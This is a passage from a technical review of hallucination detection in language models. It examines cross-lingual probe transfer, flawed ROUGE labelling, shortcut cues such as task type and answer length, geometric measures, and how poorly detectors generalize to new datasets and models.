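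Xiao and colleagues removed most of the remaining gap with a simple correction. They took the hidden states for the same questions in two languages and calculated the matrix that best converts one set into the other. After this conversion, a probe trained on one language was nearly as accurate on the second as a probe trained on the second. Shifting the hidden states by the average difference between the languages also helped a lot, though less. The conversion needs translated questions but no labelled examples in the new language, so it is practical for languages like Khmer.

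Probes trained on Khmer worked consistently well on the other languages, while probes trained on each of the other languages did worst on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states in English contain whatever it uses in Khmer plus a lot of extra detail, and that a probe trained on English comes to depend on that detail.

These probes classify questions, not answers, so their results can't show that a probe trained on English would detect a wrong answer about a capital city in Khmer. Detection of false premises may also transfer across languages more easily than detection of knowledge gaps, since the model may have learned in all eight languages that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

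### Larger losses in another experiment

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, found that detection worsened steadily as languages became scarcer in training data. Their detector summarizes the hidden states from all of a model's layers and feeds the summaries to a series of classifiers. The table gives the AUROC of their detector and of the best rival method, with Mistral 7B on HaluEval.

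| Detector | English | French | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiHaluDet* | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| Best rival | 0.954 | 0.921 | 0.784 | 0.623 |

In Bengali, the rival detector's AUROC advantage over guessing shrinks by 37%, about twice as much as that of Datta and colleagues' activation probe on Capitals. In Amharic, the rival detector's advantage shrinks by 73%.

Datta and colleagues' models wrote their own answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a model was guessing. In Alvi and colleagues' experiment, the detector had to judge answers that the model hadn't written and that had been translated from English. If the model hasn't learned a fact in Amharic, its hidden states may contain no information about whether a supplied answer is right. This would explain why detection depends more on the language in this experiment. Alvi and colleagues didn't measure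 how accurately the models answer in each language, so their results can't show whether detection falls less than accuracy does.

Translation quality may also contribute to the decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the data, and the researchers checked 100 examples per language from each of two datasets. Native speakers read the Bengali, but the researchers checked the Amharic by translating it back into English, which can miss awkward or misleading wording.

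The near-perfect English scores are also somewhat suspect. In the second dataset, based on TriviaQA, the right answers come from the original benchmark and the wrong ones from a small language model. A classifier could learn to tell the two sources apart by style, and translation might blur that difference more in some languages than in others.

### A competition in 14 languages

The broadest multilingual test so far is Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which 43 teams tried to mark the false or unsupported parts of models' answers. The data cover languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Farsi (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). Annotators highlighted any text that Wikipedia didn't support. The main score is the number of characters that both the system and most annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If a system marks ten characters,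 the annotators mark eight and six of those overlap, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, averaged 0.53 across the languages using methods that included a version of SelfCheckGPT with access to outside knowledge.

We can learn little about the effect of language by comparing a system's scores between languages, because the organizers wrote separate questions for each one. About 75% of the Hindi items have no equivalent in the other languages. The models that produced the answers also differed between languages. The organizers picked answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so the data cannot show how often models go wrong in each language.

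Unexpectedly, the annotators agreed less with each other in English (0.49) and Spanish (0.51) than in Hindi (0.80) and Basque (0.74), on the same scale of 0 to 1. Vázquez and colleagues attribute part of this difference to English, Spanish and Chinese having more annotators, since each additional person can mark something that nobody else did. A system might score lower in English simply because the English annotators agreed less about what was wrong.

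The best systems weren't confined to widely used languages. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one language model pick out suspect text and three others vote on it. Their system came first in Arabic and Basque and second in German, Swedish and Finnish. These rankings compare systems within each language, so the system could still have been less accurate in Basque than in German.

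## Re-tests of published detectors

Researchers usually test their own detectors, on data similar to their training or tuning data. In 2025, three teams re-tested published detectors under less favourable conditions. One changed how the answers were marked, another tested detectors on new datasets, and the third varied the type of error in the answers.

### Correct answers marked as hallucinations

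Many researchers label answers with ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that Zeng and colleagues also used to test HalluGuard. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has k words, the answer has n and the reference has m, the score is

F = 2k / (n + m)

and researchers often count anything below 0.3 as a hallucination.

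*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of a correct answer being scored as a hallucination. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's 12 words matches, and it scores 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more fails. Wrong answers can also pass. If a television season had 24 episodes, the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

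These mistakes were very common with Mistral 7B, whose answers tend to be wordy. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE marked only 7.8% of its answers correct, while GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, accepted 39.0%. So ROUGE rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, ROUGE's figure rose to 20.9%, even though the judge accepted slightly fewer answers (35.8%).

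Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. The researchers picked the sample to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

### What better labels do to the scores

The researchers then scored several detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives average AUROCs on three sets of questions, asked without examples in the prompt.

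| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Among established detectors, perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the new score; relative to the old score, the drop is 31.5%. Both percentages understate the decline, because perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

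Perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on Llama under the judge's labels, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that all methods drop steeply. Semantic entropy also held up best overall, so the problem with ROUGE doesn't undermine the basic case for semantic entropy. EigenScore did worse, much as HalluGuard did when Zeng and colleagues changed its labels.

When ROUGE supplied the labels, answer length predicted them better than every detector tested, on both models. This is mostly circular, since ROUGE penalizes long answers and a detector that flags long answers will match its labels. EigenScore benefits from the same circularity, because its scores correlated strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.85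 to 0.96.

Answer length is still somewhat predictive, as it was in Agnimo and colleagues' test, so a detector that can't clearly beat it on short factual questions is hard to justify. With five examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

The judge's labels are also flawed because they count refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, so refusals made up more than a quarter of the responses labeled as hallucinations. A detector could score well on those by recognizing that the model had said it didn't know, which a reader can already see.

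### Detectors that recognize the type of task

Few people can label answers about poorly documented subjects, so a developer would probably have to train a detector on better-known subjects and hope that it worked on obscure ones too. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, though they did not test transfer from well-known to obscure subjects.

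The re-tests began with RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions from web passages, summarize news and describe businesses from structured records. ReDeEP, a detector that estimates how much a response relies on the supplied text and how much on the model's memory, had one of the best published scores. But Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries, so a detector could score well just by recognizing the type of task.

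To test how well the type of task alone predicts hallucinations, the researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71. The two versions of ReDeEP reached 0.73 and 0.75, a semantic entropy probe 0.71 and SAPLMA 0.70. Within a single type of task, the rule does no better than chance (0.5), and ReDeEP did little better, scoring 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to recognize the structured records, and it made no mistakes. The shortcut was therefore easily available to the published detectors, though this doesn't prove that they use it.

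The researchers then trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. In the SQuAD test, Llama answered questions about Wikipedia passages and a larger model graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
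|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | – | 0.55 | – |

The trained detectors lost almost all of their performance when moved to different data. ReDeEP, which needs tuning instead of training, had a similar problem with Llama 3 8B. On Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied texts, it scored 0.62 when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

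The first three rows may exaggerate the failure. When the sparse autoencoder classifier was moved from SQuAD to RAGTruth, it flagged every response, and its reported AUROC was exactly 0.5000 on each task, as it would be if calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. A detector's scores often shift on new data, so that they all land on one side of the old threshold. An AUROC calculated from graded scores would still reflect any ranking that remained, and a new threshold would make the detector usable again. SAPLMA's figures seem to come from graded scores, though, and its AUROC reached only 0.55.

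Dubanowska and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences. A detector of falsehood should still work on negated sentences, so SAPLMA was probably relying partly on something other than whether the sentences were true.

### What geometric measures respond to

Some detectors need no labelled errors because they measure the shape formed by a response's hidden states. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three such measures:

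- The hidden score is (1/m) log det(HHᵀ), where H contains one hidden state for each of the m tokens. It is higher when the states are more spread out. (HalluGuard also uses a determinant, but its matrix compares ten answers instead of the tokens in one.)
- Matrix entropy takes the eigenvalues of the same matrix, rescales them to sum to 1 and calculates their entropy.
- The attention score is the average logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself.

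The re-test used a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and spoiled it by changing the number, putting a different question in the prompt, repeating the answer with conflicting numbers or cutting it off early. It then ran Llama 3.1 8B on each response. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating the worst examples from correct responses, across questions on multiplication, historical dates and counting words.

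| Measure | False | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three are good at detecting responses that answer a different question, but poor at detecting incorrect answers to the question asked. Adding "probably" or "maybe" to the template had at least as much effect as making the number false, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69.

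Incoherent responses almost always looked less suspicious than correct ones on the hidden score. Reversing the score would fix this but would ruin its performance on incomplete responses. Length may explain the pattern. The incoherent responses are long because they repeat themselves, and the incomplete ones are short. Matrix entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, while the other two measures divide by that number. If length is the explanation, these columns reveal little about coherence or completeness.

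False numbers were much easier to detect in some domains than in others. The best layer for detecting them also varied, within the model's range of 0 to 31.

| Measure | Multiplication | Historical dates | Counting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 (layer 30) | 0.69 (layer 16) | 0.53 (layer 14) |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 (layer 30) | 0.56 (layer 16) | 0.53 (layer 30) |
| Attention score | 0.86 (layer 31) | 0.75 (layer 16) | 0.65 (layer 16) |

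A detector tuned on arithmetic would use one of the last layers and probably do worse on history. Even these scores are optimistic, because the researchers picked each best layer using the test results.

Mixing the domains lowered the scores because each domain has its own typical range of detector values, so a value that is normal for a date can look suspicious for a multiplication. Mixing tasks in RAGTruth raised the scores, because the tasks had different error rates and the detector could gain by recognizing the task. A single score for a mixed dataset can therefore understate or overstate how well a detector works.

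Yeats and colleagues propose a correction that compares each answer's score with the scores of six altered versions, made by changing the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5. They subtract the average of the six scores from the original score and divide the result by the six scores' standard deviation. On the mildest errors across all domains, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.55–0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

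The improvement is large, but the test suits the method unusually well, because when an answer is off by one, one of the altered versions is the correct answer. It is less clear how to alter the name of a village founder, and a model that had never learned the name would have no basis for treating the right one differently. The experiment also tested only one model, using answers that the model didn't write.

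### Newer detectors on unfamiliar data

Several teams reported detectors in 2026 that keep some of their accuracy on new datasets. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average AUROC among them. At every layer, its detector takes the attention output, the output of the fully connected step and the running hidden state, converts each into next-token probabilities, and records the entropy. The researchers trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on another. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.678 for SAPLMA.

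However, in at least two of the four sets, HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the right and wrong answers came with the dataset. A model may assign a low probability to a supplied wrong answer, which raises the entropy, but it assigns a high probability to its own confident errors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured how much the source of the answers can matter. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own. Yang and colleagues describe their transfer test as a diagnostic and don't claim that the detector will work everywhere.

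Other results are mixed:

- *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a probe on Gemma 3 4B trained on TriviaQA reached 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on NQ-Open. One trained on the biomedical questions reached only 0.63 and 0.65 on the other two sets.
- In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral 7B scored 0.954 on the dataset it was trained on and between 0.474 and 0.737 on three other medical ones.

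Training on more varied data seems to help mainly with the kinds of data that the training set includes. A single TriLens detector trained on all four question sets did almost as well on each as a detector trained on that set alone, with a loss of about 0.014. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a harder test, with training on two datasets and testing on a third. Neither the paper's method nor a linear probe transferred reliably. Similarly, adding Urdu answers to a probe's training data helps in Urdu.

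### A separate model as the reader

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) offer the most practical approach in *Grounding Probes*. Like Obeso and colleagues, they run a linear probe on a model that didn't write the response, which they call the observer. The observer reads the source text, the question and the response, and the probe predicts whether the source supports the response. After training on 15,090 RAGTruth responses labelled by people, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88–0.89 with four observers. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42–0.73, though the researchers tried just one prompt.

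Probes trained on 100,000 or more question-answering examples, which software had labelled by word overlap and without source texts, reached only 0.64–0.72 on RAGTruth. Training on a much smaller set of human labels gave clearly better results, largely because those labels were more suitable, although other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap.

These results seem to conflict with *PARALLAX*, which reports that all 22 detectors it tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. A likely reason for the conflict is the amount of training data, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400 RAGTruth responses to train on.

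The observer probe does more than recognize the task. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each of the six writing models separately, the best probe averaged 0.86, while a rule that flags every business description would average 0.76. But the probe might also recognize which model wrote a response. GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of its business descriptions and Llama 2 13B in 95%. At the rates Dubanowska and colleagues list, a detector that used only the identity of the writing model would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on that task, almost as high as the probes' 0.86–0.88. Scoring one task and one writing model at a time would show how much of the probe's skill lies in detecting hallucinations.

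Without further training, the probes scored 0.84–0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68–0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64–0.70 on its summaries. The summary scores are disappointing because RAGTruth also contains summaries. HaluEval's supplied wrong answers to the questions may be easy to recognize, which could have raised the question scores.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend detecting something better defined than hallucinations in general, such as whether the model knows a particular person or thing, or whether it is relying on the supplied text or its memory. They also suggest marking the exact words that are wrong. Obeso and colleagues' probes for names and dates fit this advice, and they worked fairly well on unfamiliar medical questions. A narrow detector will miss other kinds of error, but its users can know which kinds. Combining detectors recovers some coverage. On RAGTruth, averaging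 the scores of the best observer probe and a model that marks unsupported words raised the AUROC to 0.92, from 0.89 and 0.86 separately.

### The models tested and the models in use

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. *The Illusion of Progress* used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Yeats and colleagues used one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent effect of size. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.63 with Gemma 3 4B and 0.87 with Qwen2.5 72B, but on another set of questions it scored 0.90 and 0.89.

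Unlike these models, many commercial assistants reason at length or search the web before they answer, and customers can't read their hidden states. Even with access, a new model would need a new probe. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), three kinds of detector were each trained on one of three 8-billion-parameter models, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when they were applied to the others. Observer probes avoid this problem because they always read the same model. Rathmayr and colleagues found that leaving one writing model out of the training data lowered performance by at most about 0.02.

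The little direct evidence on how detectors perform on closed models is old. The observer probe's AUROC was 0.81 on GPT-4's responses and 0.82 on GPT-3.5's, lower than on any of the four open models. All six models date from 2023, and only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses contained a hallucination, so the GPT-4 score is imprecise. Researchers have measured how often much newer commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, make unsupported statements, but those measurements don't show how well a detector would catch them.

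OpenAI's hallucination rates for o3 and o4-mini and its calibration charts for GPT-4 describe the models without a detector, so they don't show how well a detector would work on them. Outsiders could test an observer probe, resampling or document checks on a current closed model, but they would first have to find and label enough of its errors. That is harder when the model makes few errors, and harder still on subjects where labellers have little to check its answers against.
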